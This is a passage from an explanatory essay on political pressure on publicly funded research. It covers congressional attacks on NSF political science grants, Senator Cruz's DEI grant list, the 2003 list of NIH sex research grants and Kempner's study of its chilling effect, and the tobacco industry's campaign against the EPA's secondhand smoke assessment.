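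Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, avoided Baird's objection by targeting a whole field instead of choosing among projects. In 2009 he asked the Senate to stop the NSF from funding any political science, but the Senate voted him down. Jeff Flake of Arizona, who had a master's degree in political science, won House approval for a similar ban in 2012, but it did not become law. Political science was a convenient target because it had its own program, which an amendment could name, and the program cost only about $10 million a year, so few outsiders would miss it.

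### The Coburn amendment of 2013

Coburn tried again in March 2013, when Congress had to pass a spending bill to keep the government open. The first draft of his amendment would have ended all NSF funding for political science and moved $7 million of it to the National Cancer Institute, according to The Monkey Cage's *Political Science, NSF Funding, and the National Interest* (2013). Barbara Mikulski, the Maryland Democrat managing the bill, negotiated a compromise, and the Senate accepted it by voice vote, which leaves no record of who supported it. The full bill passed the Senate 73 to 26 and the House 318 to 109.

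*Updated Text of the Coburn Amendment* (The Monkey Cage, 2013) reproduces the final text, which had three clauses. Clause (a) barred the NSF from spending money on its Political Science Program, except for projects that the NSF director certified as "promoting national security or the economic interests of the United States". Clause (b) required the director to publish the reason for each certification on the NSF's website. Clause (c) allowed the NSF to spend the program's remaining money on other research that did not duplicate work other agencies were funding.

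How much the amendment would restrict research depended on how the NSF read clause (a). Opponents said in PR Newswire's *Senate Delivers a Devastating Blow to the Integrity of the Scientific Process* that the amendment put the study of democracy out of bounds. The American National Election Studies, which had surveyed voters around every presidential election since the 1950s, seemed at risk. But almost any research on government has some bearing on the economy. In ScienceInsider's *NSF Cedes Little Ground on Political Science Reviews* (2013), a critic who called the amendment "outrageous" also said that its language seemed to allow a broad interpretation. The NSF kept its usual review process and trained reviewers to apply the new criteria as well.

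The NSF then cancelled the next round, announcing that it would take no new political science proposals in August 2013. It blamed uncertainty over its 2014 budget, but The Verge's *NSF dodges congressional politics by canceling 2013 political science research funding* reports that scientists mostly blamed the amendment. Their explanation is more convincing, because the whole agency faced an uncertain budget and that alone does not explain why political science lost a round. Clauses (b) and (c) also gave officials a reason to hold back. Each certification would have given Coburn's staff another title to ridicule, with the director's signature on it, whereas money moved to another program required no public defense.

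The saving was about a thousandth of one per cent of a $984 billion bill. The cut mattered much more to political science. The political scientist Robert Putnam told The Harvard Crimson that the NSF was "by far the most important funder" of the discipline's basic research. Scholars with NSF grants had to plan their work before anyone knew how to interpret the rule. Boston University's *Congress Cuts Political Science Research Grants* quotes one of the university's own researchers, John Gerring, who was building a large historical database with NSF money and said he had no idea whether his project would survive.

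The restriction was a rider, and it lapsed after ten months, in January 2014, when Congress left it out of the next full spending law. Attacks on grant titles continued. That May, the House passed an amendment against a single $931,000 grant on climate change and tea growing in China, again by voice vote, according to Social Science Space.

### The case for questioning grants

Proxmire, Campbell and Coburn all relied on the sound principle that Congress, which raises the money, has to answer for how agencies spend it. Hutchinson himself accepted this under oath when he said that "any expenditure of public funds is a matter of public interest". Legislators who would rather pay for cancer research than political science are making a choice about priorities, and peer reviewers have no special authority over that choice. Political scientists are qualified to rank proposals in their field, but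 they are less well placed to say how much the country should spend on it.

Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, based a bill on this principle. It required every NSF grant to be in the national interest, and the House passed it in 2016. Its supporters said in the Congressional Record (2016) that scientists would still make the decisions but would no longer get "a blank check signed by the taxpayer". Smith added that every frivolous grant left less for worthwhile research, citing examples such as $487,000 for a study of Viking-era textiles in Iceland. The House rejected an amendment that would have defined the national interest by the NSF's founding mission, according to AIP's *House Passes Scientific Research in the National Interest Act*.

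The argument justifies debating budgets and review criteria in public. It gives much less support to judging a study by its title, which is little guide to the work's quality or possible uses. Supporters of research usually reply with examples of odd-sounding projects that proved useful, such as the work on monkeys' brains that led to thought-controlled artificial limbs, and some members of Congress back a Golden Goose Award for such projects. But a few successes are no more representative than the silly titles. To find out whether the NSF wastes money, Congress would need qualified reviewers to read a random sample of grants.

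### Senator Cruz's list

In October 2024 Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a report on NSF grants awarded under President Biden. The committee's *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research* says the report identified 3,483 grants, worth more than $2.05 billion, that allegedly promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist" perspectives. That is about 20 times the number of Golden Fleeces Proxmire gave in 13 years. Proxmire's staff had spent hours on each award, which nobody could do for thousands of grants.

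Cruz did not release the full list until 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office, so for four months researchers could not check most of the labels. By then he chaired the committee, and he asked the NSF to give the grants "significant scrutiny" (The Cornell Daily Sun, *Sen. Cruz-Led Investigation Labels $18M in Cornell Research Grants*, 2025). One of the grants had helped middle school pupils broadcast the 2024 solar eclipse to children elsewhere in the country (Connecticut Public, 2025).

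The blog Astral Codex Ten then read a random sample from the database and published the result under the title *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*. The figure is one blogger's judgement, and a stricter or looser reader would get a different one. Still, a list on which a large share of the entries do not match the description is a poor basis for cancelling grants. Cruz's own claim that the Biden administration had required all federally funded research to incorporate DEI suggests how the errors arose. If he was right, applicants in every subject had a reason to add a sentence about DEI, and that sentence would reveal little about what they were studying.

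Unlike Coburn, Cruz did not need a majority in both houses, because the executive branch was willing to act on its own. He and other Republicans cited the findings in support of Trump's order against DEI spending, according to The College Fix's *‘Sloppy’: Some scholars say the list includes grants that aren’t DEI*, and in April 2025 the NSF began to terminate grants. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, counts 1,041 terminations that month, worth $613 million, with science education losing the most. After comparing them with Cruz's list, Thimons concluded that the NSF had cut more than Cruz had asked for. But even if every terminated grant had been on the list, about 70 per cent of the list would have escaped that month's cuts. The list probably helped officials to find targets and defend their choices, but they clearly used other criteria too.

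The word "misinformation" in an abstract may have led the NSF to terminate a grant on AI literacy. Casey Fiesler, of the University of Colorado Boulder, had three NSF grants and considered this one "totally safe", but the NSF ended it more than a year early without an official explanation. She told The New York Times (2025) that she suspected the word was the reason. This is only a guess, but the NSF had just announced that it would end grants for research on misinformation, and an official searching abstracts for the term would have found hers.

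## Listing grants: the 2003 scrutiny of NIH research on sexual behavior and HIV

An attack on research grants can change a field even if no grants are cancelled. In 2003 a conservative Christian group listed 157 researchers with NIH grants, most of them for work on sexual behaviour, drug use or HIV. The NIH defended every grant and nobody lost funding. *The Chilling Effect* (2008), by the sociologist Joanna Kempner, reports a later survey of the targeted researchers, in which about half of those who responded said they had begun removing risky words from their applications.

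A researcher whose name is on such a list will have to apply again within a few years, and she can guess which topics and words drew attention. She may avoid those words, pick a safer study or stop applying. Agency officials may encourage this, since they would rather not defend the same project twice. To an outsider who doesn't see these changes, the attack seems to have failed.

Sex researchers also knew that the government had cancelled such work before.

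### The cancelled surveys of 1991

In the late 1980s there was no vaccine or cure for AIDS, so slowing the epidemic depended on changing people's behaviour. Nobody knew much about that behaviour, and the main American data were Kinsey's, by then 40 years old. The Reagan administration wanted a proper national survey, and a University of Chicago team began designing one in January 1988. Stuart Michaels, a member of the team, recalls in *Sex in America* that health agencies even asked them to hurry.

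Louis Sullivan, the secretary of health and human services, halted a survey of adults' sexual behaviour in 1989 after William Dannemeyer, a conservative Republican congressman from California, attacked it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *One Congressman's Fight Against a Sexual 'Conspiracy'*. In May 1991 the NIH announced an $18 million award to the University of North Carolina for the American Teenage Study, a five-year project on behaviour that led to pregnancy and sexually transmitted disease. Sullivan cancelled it two months later. His spokesman told Education Week, in *Sullivan Kills Controversial Survey on Teenage Sex* (1991), that Sullivan recognised the "overwhelming need" to reduce both but worried about the message the survey might send.

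Dannemeyer then tried to ban federal surveys of sexual behaviour. The House chose a substitute from Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, that allowed them if ethics and peer review boards approved. In September, Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, proposed moving $10 million from sex surveys to a program that promoted teenage abstinence. He said the surveys were meant to "legitimize homosexual lifestyles". Daniel Patrick Moynihan, one of the few senators with a background in social science, replied that surveys uncover trends nobody has predicted. Opponents tried to set the amendment aside but lost by 66 votes to 34, and the Senate adopted it by voice vote. The Consortium of Social Science Associations suggested in its newsletter that senators were afraid to oppose Helms on a recorded vote about sex (COSSA, 1991). House and Senate negotiators later dropped the transfer but withheld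 the money for the teenage study, according to Boonstra's *The 'Add Health' Survey*.

By then NIH officials were holding back research without being ordered to. Edward Laumann, who led the Chicago team, had just won more than $1 million for a smaller study of how 2,500 adults in two cities chose their sexual partners. Reviewers had rated it very highly, but the NIH postponed it indefinitely. Wendy Baldwin, whose branch had approved the grant, said "we felt it just wasn't a good time to go ahead", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Agency Shelves Sex Study Out of Fear of Political Reaction*. She hoped things would settle down by the next year's budget.

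In June 1993 Congress permanently prohibited the department from conducting or supporting the teenage study or the planned adult survey, known as SHARP. CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* reproduces the clause. But the same law called for a broad study of adolescent health, which became Add Health, a $25 million project led by one of the two people who had originally proposed the cancelled study. It covered smoking, drinking, drugs and violence as well as sex, and about 90,000 pupils filled in its first questionnaire. Research on teenagers' sex lives therefore continued as part of a larger and more expensive study.

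There was no such successor for adults. Eight private foundations paid for the Chicago survey instead, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The team had planned 15,000 interviews but could afford only 3,432, while similar surveys in Britain and France each reached about 18,000 people or more. Private funding also let the researchers restore questions on masturbation and fantasy that they had cut to satisfy officials. Of the people they approached, 80 per cent took part.

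The results should have reassured Helms. COSSA (1994) reported that more than 80 per cent of Americans had had one sexual partner or none in the past year, and that 2.8 per cent of men called themselves homosexual or bisexual, far below the 10 per cent that people often quoted at the time. But if half the sample were men, 2.8 per cent comes to fewer than 50 people, too few for a detailed study of the group that AIDS had hit hardest. The original design would have included about 200.

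### The Toomey amendment

By 2003 the NIH was funding many studies of sexual behaviour, and critics were attacking individual grants. In March, Jeff Flake, who later tried to defund political science, and other House members wrote to the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni. They asked why "viewing pornography" took priority over research on disease, The Washington Times (2003) reported.

On 10 July Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed an amendment to end NIH funding for four grants, worth about $1.5 million that year. The grants funded research on the sex lives of older men, Asian sex workers in San Francisco, gay and transgender Native Americans, and how mood affects sexual risk-taking. Toomey then added a fifth grant, for a study of the people living around a panda reserve in China. "Who thinks this stuff up?" he asked, according to the Congressional Record (2003).

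Toomey's argument was more careful than the question suggests. He praised the NIH, left it to decide how to spend the money instead, and said that private donors could support the research. He argued that because Congress controlled the budget, it had to correct an agency's mistakes. But he described one project only as a study of "San Francisco's Asian prostitutes and masseuses". According to its abstract, as reported in *Amendments to Labor/HHS Appropriations* (2003), a briefing on the day's votes, the study would examine "drug use and HIV-related behaviors" among these women. It therefore concerned one of the devastating diseases that Toomey wanted the NIH to concentrate on.

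Ralph Regula, the Ohio Republican in charge of the bill, replied that someone had picked the grants from a database with a single paragraph on each of 40,000 projects. The House rejected the amendment 212 to 210, according to *Politicizing research or responsible oversight?* (2003).

### The list and the telephone calls

The critics tried again at a joint hearing of a House and a Senate committee on 2 October. Michael Ferguson, a New Jersey Republican, asked Zerhouni to explain the benefits of ten grants, the original five and five more. Zerhouni's staff later asked the House committee for a list of the ten, but someone there sent the wrong document. California Healthline's *NIH Notifies Researchers That Congress Questions Some HIV/AIDS, Sexuality Studies* describes it as a much longer list, prepared by the Traditional Values Coalition, of grants worth $100 million. Counts of the grants on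 that list range from "close to 200" in the Association for Psychological Science's *NIH Research Under Scrutiny* to more than 250 in Kempner's article.

The coalition had compiled its list carelessly. The list included several dozen expired grants and at least three dead researchers, according to Gay City News' *Right Wing Group Goes Too Far*. The Center for Effective Government reported that Waxman suspected health department officials of helping, because some of the information was not public. The coalition insisted that it had compiled the list itself. Most of the researchers assumed that someone had searched the NIH's public grant database for keywords. A keyword search would explain most of the entries, but not the information that Waxman said was not public.

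NIH staff then contacted the researchers on the longer list. They asked for "thumbnail descriptions" of each project's public benefit and warned that Congress might investigate, according to The Advocate (2003). Waxman called the document a "hit list" and objected that scientists were having to justify grants that had already passed peer review. The calls probably frightened researchers more than the list did, because the NIH, unlike the coalition, had power over their funding. A researcher could not easily tell whether the official calling planned to defend her work or stop supporting it.

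Kempner writes that Republicans apologised for the mistake and asked the NIH to ignore the list. Zerhouni had every grant on it reviewed anyway. In January 2004 he told Congress that all the studies were scientifically sound, and that research on sexual behaviour had to be "one of our highest priorities" because of the suffering that related diseases caused. Scientific societies also defended the grants. According to The Advocate (2004), Andrea Lafferty, the coalition's director, called Zerhouni's argument superficial. The NIH kept funding the research, so lost money cannot explain the researchers' later behaviour.

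### Kempner's study

Kempner set out to study the 162 researchers who were on the coalition's list or whose grants members of Congress had singled out in July or October. Between October 2005 and June 2006 she interviewed 30 of them by telephone, for about an hour each. She used the interviews to design a questionnaire, which she sent to all 162. Eighty-two completed it, a response rate of 51 per cent.

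Of those 82, 71 per cent agreed the controversy had created a chilling effect, and 55 per cent thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour. Yet only 34 per cent believed their own chances of funding had fallen. Kempner attributes this difference to researchers expecting to keep their funding by censoring themselves.

Respondents mostly changed their wording, and 51 per cent had removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "homophobia", "AIDS", "sex workers" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later applications. One now claimed to study "women at risk" instead of sex workers. Most thought such changes were cosmetic, and several said that NIH officials had recommended them, but one researcher felt that following the advice could amount to "doing a different project".

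Twenty-four per cent of the researchers went further and changed the research itself. Seven per cent reframed their studies, including one who switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying married heterosexual couples. The other 17 per cent dropped studies or chose not to renew them. One researcher said in an interview that the team "kind of sat on" a proposal about men who have sex with men, although reviewers had already commented on it and it only needed revising. Other abandoned topics included condom use, abortion and childhood sexual abuse. Kempner's slides, published by COSSA (2015), also list the effects of law enforcement on HIV.

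Four people changed their careers because of the controversy. Two left jobs where they had to fund their own salaries with grants and took jobs with guaranteed pay. A third moved abroad, and the fourth left academic research.

A few researchers reacted with defiance, though even they censored themselves. Kempner writes in the abstract that about 10 per cent became more committed to their research. In the body of the article, however, this is the share who felt "pride" at being on the list, and another 37 per cent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Pride is not quite the same as commitment, although several people said the attack had motivated them to finish their work.

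A quarter of the respondents said they were more likely to look for money outside the NIH, but all except eight had already applied to the NIH again. In interviews, researchers explained that only federal grants could pay for projects on the scale they wanted. The same problem of scale weakened Toomey's suggestion that donors could take over. When private money rescued the Chicago survey, it paid for less than a quarter of the planned interviews.

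### How far to trust the figures

Kempner relied on what people told her two or three years after the events, and she had no comparison group. Sex researchers whom the coalition overlooked may also have been changing their wording, since applicants had done this before 2003 and the Bush administration was putting pressure on sexual health research in other ways. Kempner therefore counted only changes that respondents blamed on this controversy. That helps, but people can be wrong about why they changed course, and she acknowledges that her study cannot establish cause and effect.

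The survey points to large effects despite its low response rate. Even if none of the 80 people who did not reply had changed anything, about 26 per cent of all the targeted researchers would have removed words and about 9 per cent would have dropped a study, though the list caused nobody to lose a grant. The real shares may be higher than the survey suggests, since three people refused to take part because they feared that someone would subpoena the data.

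Kempner studied only researchers successful enough to have won NIH grants, so her study missed the graduate students who read about the list and chose another subject, and who were probably easier to deter.

### What disguised wording costs

Removing a word from an abstract hides the grant from critics who search for that word, but also from everyone else who does. Some of the researchers complained that they could no longer find the most innovative projects in the NIH database. Kempner faced the same problem when she considered checking whether funding for sexuality research had fallen, because the grants no longer contained the words she would have searched for. Researchers who disguise their grants will struggle to prove that their field has lost funding, or to show what it achieved with the funding it kept.

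Members of Congress, including those who want to oversee the NIH honestly, also learn less when grant applicants avoid naming their subject. Toomey was right that members have a duty to know what they are paying for.

Disguising a grant's subject can also make the grant harder to defend if critics find it anyway. The best short answer to Toomey's description of the massage parlour study was that its abstract mentioned HIV, but "AIDS" was among the words that researchers later deleted. If an abstract refers only to "women at risk", the agency has less to cite in the grant's defense, and critics can also accuse the applicant of hiding something.

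Misinformation researchers have had a stronger reason to change their wording since April 2025, when the NSF terminated grants instead of defending them. Fiesler suspects that she lost a grant because of one word in her abstract, and other applicants may now avoid that word whether or not she is right. But Kempner's percentages may not apply to misinformation researchers. Termination is a harsher penalty and should make people more cautious, while new wording may protect them less than it did in 2003. A rephrased abstract can escape a keyword search, but under the executive order of August 2025 senior political appointees review awards, and they can read the whole application.

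## Disputing the standard of evidence: the tobacco industry and the EPA report on secondhand smoke

Opponents of a research field can argue that its findings shouldn't count as evidence instead of attacking its grants. The American tobacco industry did this to research on secondhand smoke in the 1990s. Its lawyers and consultants criticised individual studies, which is legitimate, but they also pressed for general rules about what evidence the government could use. Such a rule can sound neutral and still exclude most of a field's research. For example, if officials may rely only on studies that find at least a doubling of risk, they have to ignore research on weak but widespread hazards, even if nobody has found a mistake in it.

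The industry had a lot to lose from evidence that smoke harmed people other than the smoker. Cigarette companies could answer most warnings about smoking by saying that smokers had chosen the risk, but they could not say this about a waitress or a smoker's wife. The evidence therefore made a strong case for banning smoking indoors.

### How the EPA reached its estimate

In 1982 the Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, thought the evidence insufficient to conclude that secondhand smoke caused lung cancer. By 1986 he had concluded that it did, and the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, agreed. One reason was the evidence from smokers. The Council's *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (1986) noted that at low to average levels of smoking, their risk rises roughly in proportion to the number of cigarettes, with no apparent threshold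 below which smoke is harmless.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then made its own assessment. Its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, reviewed one draft in 1990 and a heavily revised one in 1992. The EPA's *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (1992) came out on 7 January 1993 and classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen.

The EPA's staff and contractors examined 30 studies from eight countries. In most of them, epidemiologists found women with lung cancer who said they had never smoked, found similar women without cancer, and compared how many in each group had husbands who smoked. They expressed the result as a relative risk, where 1 means no difference and 1.19 means the disease was 19 per cent more common among the wives of smokers.

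Two errors bias such figures in opposite directions. Some women who say they never smoked did smoke, and because smokers tend to marry each other, a few cancers caused by the women's own smoking are wrongly attributed to their husbands' smoking. The EPA lowered its figures to correct for this. But the wives of nonsmokers also breathe smoke at work and elsewhere, so comparing them with the wives of smokers understates the effect of secondhand smoke.

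The table gives the pooled results after the first correction. The EPA published 90 per cent confidence intervals, which show the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The last column converts them to the more usual 95 per cent.

| Studies pooled | Relative risk | 90% interval | 95% interval (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece (2) | 2.00 | 1.42–2.83 | 1.33–3.02 |
| Hong Kong (4) | 1.61 | 1.25–2.06 | 1.20–2.17 |
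| Japan (5) | 1.44 | 1.13–1.85 | 1.07–1.93 |
| United States (11) | 1.19 | 1.04–1.35 | 1.02–1.39 |
| United States, most exposed women (7) | 1.38 | 1.13–1.70 | 1.08–1.76 |

When the EPA combined all four Chinese studies, it found no association. Two of them came from areas where other indoor smoke was so heavy that it could have hidden the smaller effect of secondhand smoke. The other two, combined, did show an association.

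To estimate deaths, the EPA started from the American figure of 1.19 and corrected for the second error. It calculated that a smoker's wife had a relative risk of 1.59 compared with a woman who breathed no tobacco smoke, and that a nonsmoker's wife with ordinary exposure outside the home had one of 1.34. It then applied these ratios to the population and estimated about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among nonsmokers: 1,500 women and 500 men who had never smoked, and 1,000 former smokers.

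This estimate of 3,000 deaths is much less certain than the finding that secondhand smoke causes cancer. The EPA attributed only 800 of the deaths to spouses' smoking, which most of the studies had measured. It attributed the other 2,200 to exposure at work and in social life, which it inferred largely from traces of nicotine in nonsmokers' bodies. Varying the two most uncertain numbers separately gave totals from 400 to 7,000. The EPA thought these extremes unlikely and described its confidence in the estimate of 3,000 as "medium to high".

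### The dispute over the 90 per cent interval

The tobacco industry accused the EPA of ignoring contrary evidence as soon as the assessment appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The EPA's critics soon made a more damaging charge, that the agency had changed its statistical test to get the answer it wanted. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1994) complained that 10 of the 11 American studies had found no statistically significant link, so the agency "simply changed its research rules" and combined the studies.

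Lung cancer is rare among nonsmokers, and seven of the 11 studies had fewer than 45 cases each, so they would usually have missed a modest effect even if it was real. Pooling studies is a normal response to this problem. A 95 per cent interval leaves 2.5 per cent of the probability outside it on each side, while a 90 per cent interval leaves 5 per cent. The lawyer Nathan Schachtman points out in *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests* that switching to the 90 per cent interval amounted to replacing a two-tailed test, which checks for an effect in either direction, with a one-tailed test, which checks only for harm. This makes it easier to call a harmful effect significant.

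In *Setting the Record Straight* (1994), the EPA argued that one-tailed tests are appropriate when earlier evidence shows which direction an effect would take, and that nobody expected diluted tobacco smoke to prevent lung cancer. For bronchitis and ear infections in children, where it had less evidence from smokers, it had used two-tailed tests and 95 per cent intervals. The agency also said that both of its public drafts had used one-tailed tests for lung cancer. Schachtman repeats the plaintiffs' complaint that the EPA moved from 95 to 90 per cent confidence intervals without explanation. Both statements could be true, because the drafts could have reported 95 per cent intervals alongside one-tailed tests.

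The published numbers are enough to check whether using a 90 per cent confidence interval instead of a 95 per cent one mattered. Confidence intervals for a relative risk are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithms of 1.04 and 1.35 are 0.039 and 0.300, so half the width of the interval is about 0.130. Half the width of a 90 per cent interval is 1.645 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.079. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.155, on each side of 0.174, the logarithm of 1.19. Converted back from logarithms, the 95 per cent interval is about 1.02 to 1.39.

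That range barely excludes 1, so the pooled result of the 11 American studies was also significant by the conventional test. Printing both the 90 and 95 per cent intervals would have saved officials a great deal of trouble. The calculation does not show why they chose 90 per cent. It also does not rule out a bias that all the studies shared, such as worse diets in smokers' households, because confidence intervals only account for chance.

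The result also depended on which studies the EPA included. Critics said it had left out a large 1992 Missouri study by Ross Brownson and colleagues, which found no overall increase in risk, though it did find a significant increase among the women whose husbands had smoked most. Adding that study alone would have pulled the pooled relative risk toward 1, possibly far enough for the 95 per cent interval to include 1. But it had appeared after the EPA's cut-off date, as had a Florida study that found a 60 per cent increase. By 1999 there were 40 studies worldwide, and pooling them gave a relative risk of 1.20 for smokers' wives, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.12 to 1.29, so the result's statistical significance no longer depends on the choice of test.

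The EPA said it had not relied on the pooled figure to classify secondhand smoke as a carcinogen. A defender of the assessment agreed in a debate published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saying that the agency had pooled the studies only to estimate the number of deaths. The EPA based the classification partly on the fact that secondhand smoke contains the same carcinogens that smokers inhale, and partly on the pattern of results across studies. All 17 studies that recorded how much the husbands smoked found a higher risk among the most exposed women. Ten of the 14 that could test for a trend found that risk rose significantly with exposure. This trend is better evidence than the pooled figure of 1.19, because a bias that only separated smokers' wives from other women would be less likely to make risk rise steadily with the number of cigarettes.

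The argument about confidence intervals also drew attention away from the report's findings on children. The EPA estimated that secondhand smoke caused 150,000 to 300,000 cases of bronchitis and pneumonia a year in babies and toddlers. According to the agency, the industry neither acknowledged nor disputed this in its publicity campaign.

### The lawsuit

In June 1993 Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, a tobacco growers' cooperative and others sued the EPA in North Carolina. They relied mainly on the Radon Act of 1986, which required the EPA to study indoor air with the help of an advisory group that included industry, but barred the agency from regulating indoor air under that program. The plaintiffs alleged that the assessment was really a regulation, that the EPA had kept them off the advisory group, and that the carcinogen classification was arbitrary and broke the agency's guidelines.

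William Osteen, the federal judge in the case, had gone against the industry a year earlier by ruling that the Food and Drug Administration could regulate cigarettes. But in July 1998 he sided with the companies on most points, though he rejected their claim that the assessment was an unauthorised regulation. He wrote that the EPA had "publicly committed to a conclusion before research had begun", and that using its normal methods and the studies it chose, it "did not demonstrate a statistically significant association" with lung cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact*. He annulled the six chapters on lung cancer and left those on children's illnesses in place.

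If he meant a 95 per cent interval by normal methods, the recomputed figure shows that he was wrong about significance. His finding about the advisory group was stronger. Congress had required the group to include an industry representative, and he thought that answering the industry's objections during the research might have changed the conclusion. The EPA had considered some of those objections. One appendix compares its correction for women who concealed their smoking with that of Peter Lee, a statistician who consulted for tobacco companies, but this did not give the industry the representation that the law required.

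In December 2002 the appeals court threw out Osteen's ruling and ordered him to dismiss the case, without deciding whether he was right about the science. Courts can normally review an agency's action only if it has legal consequences. Judge Widener explained in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002) that the assessment bound nobody and that Congress had forbidden the EPA to use the Radon Act to regulate. The court did not count pressure on third parties as a legal consequence, even though the government had cited the assessment when it banned smoking in its own vehicles.

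The Washington Legal Foundation's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* presents the business objection that an official cancer label can badly damage a company, and that the company ought to be able to challenge it in court. The objection has merit, since Osteen had written that the label would have "far-reaching consequences", and under the appeals court's reasoning a company has no legal remedy if an agency gets the science wrong. But the 2002 decision is useful protection for researchers, because the alternative would let any industry sue over any official assessment that hurt its sales, giving agencies a strong reason to publish fewer of them.

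The lawsuit probably had little effect on smoking rules. California Healthline's *Secondhand Smoke* reported in 1998 that Osteen's ruling should have little effect on local bans, because the EPA did not regulate indoor smoking and cities could set their own policies. Cities also had other evidence to cite. But for more than four years, the industry could say that a federal judge had rejected the EPA's conclusions.

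### The "sound science" campaign

While the case was in court, the industry tried to change how people judged evidence. Philip Morris and a public relations firm created the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which Steven Milloy later ran. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway write in the Los Angeles Times' *Seeds of doubt against climate science* that the coalition tried to discredit research its backers disliked by calling it "junk science". Milloy's website also attacked work on climate change, acid rain and pesticides. Criticising many kinds of research was useful to a cigarette company because it would make the group look less like a tobacco lobby.

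The campaign produced a handbook, *Bad Science: A Resource Book*, which supplied quotations and newspaper articles to people who wanted to attack regulators. It called the EPA the agency most guilty of adjusting science to fit policies it had already chosen. The accusation was effective partly because it had some support inside the agency. In 1992 an EPA-appointed panel reported that many people, including EPA staff, perceived the agency's science as "adjusted to fit policy".

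Philip Morris also promoted guidelines for "good epidemiology". Some of the recommendations were sensible, but the company wanted epidemiologists to treat a relative risk below 2 as too weak to act on. Small relative risks do call for some caution, because a modest bias can produce them. But a fixed threshold of 2 would have excluded every pooled result in the table except the Greek one, however many studies agreed. *Beyond nutrition and physical activity*, an article on how the food industry influences research, describes the tobacco companies' program as an attempt to shape the standards of scientific proof. Smoking itself raises the risk of lung cancer more than tenfold, so the rule would have removed most of the case against secondhand smoke without weakening the case against smoking.

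### The data-access laws

Two short clauses, passed in large spending laws without congressional hearings, gave critics of regulation new tools. Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama added the first in 1998. It required the White House budget office to make data from federally funded research available through the Freedom of Information Act. The budget office narrowed this to data behind published findings that the government had used in making rules, and it exempted personal and medical information. The second clause, from 2000, is known as the Data Quality Act. It requires agencies to issue guidelines on the quality and objectivity of the information they publish and to let affected people request corrections.

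Critics often attribute both laws to the tobacco industry. *The Science for Profit Model*, a review of how corporations influence science, claims more broadly that several industries have tried, sometimes successfully, to change how policymakers use evidence. The link to tobacco is clearest for the Data Quality Act. Jim Tozzi, the former budget official who drafted it, ran a consulting firm that Philip Morris had paid to work on the EPA's secondhand smoke assessment. That job may well have given him the idea, although he had been interested in reviewing agencies' work since his years in government.

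The more immediate cause of the Shelby Amendment was a dispute over air pollution. In 1997 the EPA tightened its limits on fine particles in the air, relying heavily on a Harvard study of about 8,000 people in six cities. The researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality and would not release the raw data. Manufacturers and power companies faced large costs from the new limits and wanted those records. Philip Morris also wanted access to epidemiologists' data, but the amendment would probably have found enough support without the company.

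The laws were also weaker than their opponents had feared. In 2006 the court that had dismissed the tobacco case held that the Data Quality Act gives outsiders no legally enforceable right to accurate information. The Shelby Amendment has a more lasting defect. It applies only to publicly funded research, so a company can request the data behind a university study that hurts it, but the university has no equivalent right to data from the company's own studies.

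### Pressure on Glantz and Fischer

The industry and its allies also put pressure on individual researchers. Stanton Glantz, of the University of California, San Francisco, was one of the scientists the EPA thanked for supplying material for its assessment. He also had a grant from the National Cancer Institute to study how tobacco companies influenced state politics. In a 1995 report, the House Appropriations Committee singled out the grant and told the institute to stop funding it. Members could reasonably ask whether a cancer institute should fund research on campaign contributions. The committee's instruction was not legally binding, however, and the institute did not cancel the grant.

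Paul Fischer, of the Medical College of Georgia, had less protection. In 1991 he and his colleagues published a study in which 229 children aged three to six matched brand logos with products. About 91 per cent of the six-year-olds matched Joe Camel, the cartoon character in R.J. Reynolds's advertisements, with a cigarette, roughly as many as matched the Disney Channel's logo with Mickey Mouse. The company subpoenaed Fischer's records for a California lawsuit to which he was not a party, and asked for the children's names and telephone numbers.

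A company accused of advertising to children is entitled to test the evidence, but it could do that by repeating the experiment with other children, without identifying the original participants. R.J. Reynolds also obtained research records through Georgia's open records law, which applied because Fischer's employer was a public college. Fischer received little help from the college and later left for private practice. Climate scientists at public universities have since faced similar demands for their records.

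Glantz's university had behaved very differently. In 1994 someone anonymously sent him several thousand pages of internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The company sued the university to get them back and lost. In July 1995 the university put the papers on the internet.

### What the industry's documents showed

Far more documents followed in 1998, when the companies had to release millions of pages as part of their settlement with the attorneys general of 46 states (Smith and McDaniel, 2016). In *The Policy Dystopia Model*, Smith and McDaniel, who are public health researchers, write that the papers showed the industry had paid researchers, designed studies and set up its own organisations and journals to create doubt about the harm from smoking and secondhand smoke.

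Before then, scientists who suspected that the industry was organising its critics had to infer this from who paid whom. The documents provided evidence that could prove it in court. The Justice Department had sued the major companies under a racketeering law written to deal with organised crime, and in August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public, including about the dangers of secondhand smoke. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. The companies later had to publish corrections, including a statement that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in adults who do not smoke.

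The judgment gave outsiders reason to put less weight on the industry's complaints about method. When Philip Morris asked for stricter standards in 1993, an official could take the request as honest doubt about weak evidence. That was much harder after 2006, because the company's own files showed that creating doubt had been a goal from the start. The judgment did not make the EPA's estimate of 1.19 any more accurate, however, and the industry's criticisms could still be correct even if they were made in bad faith.

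### From "secret science" to "gold standard science"

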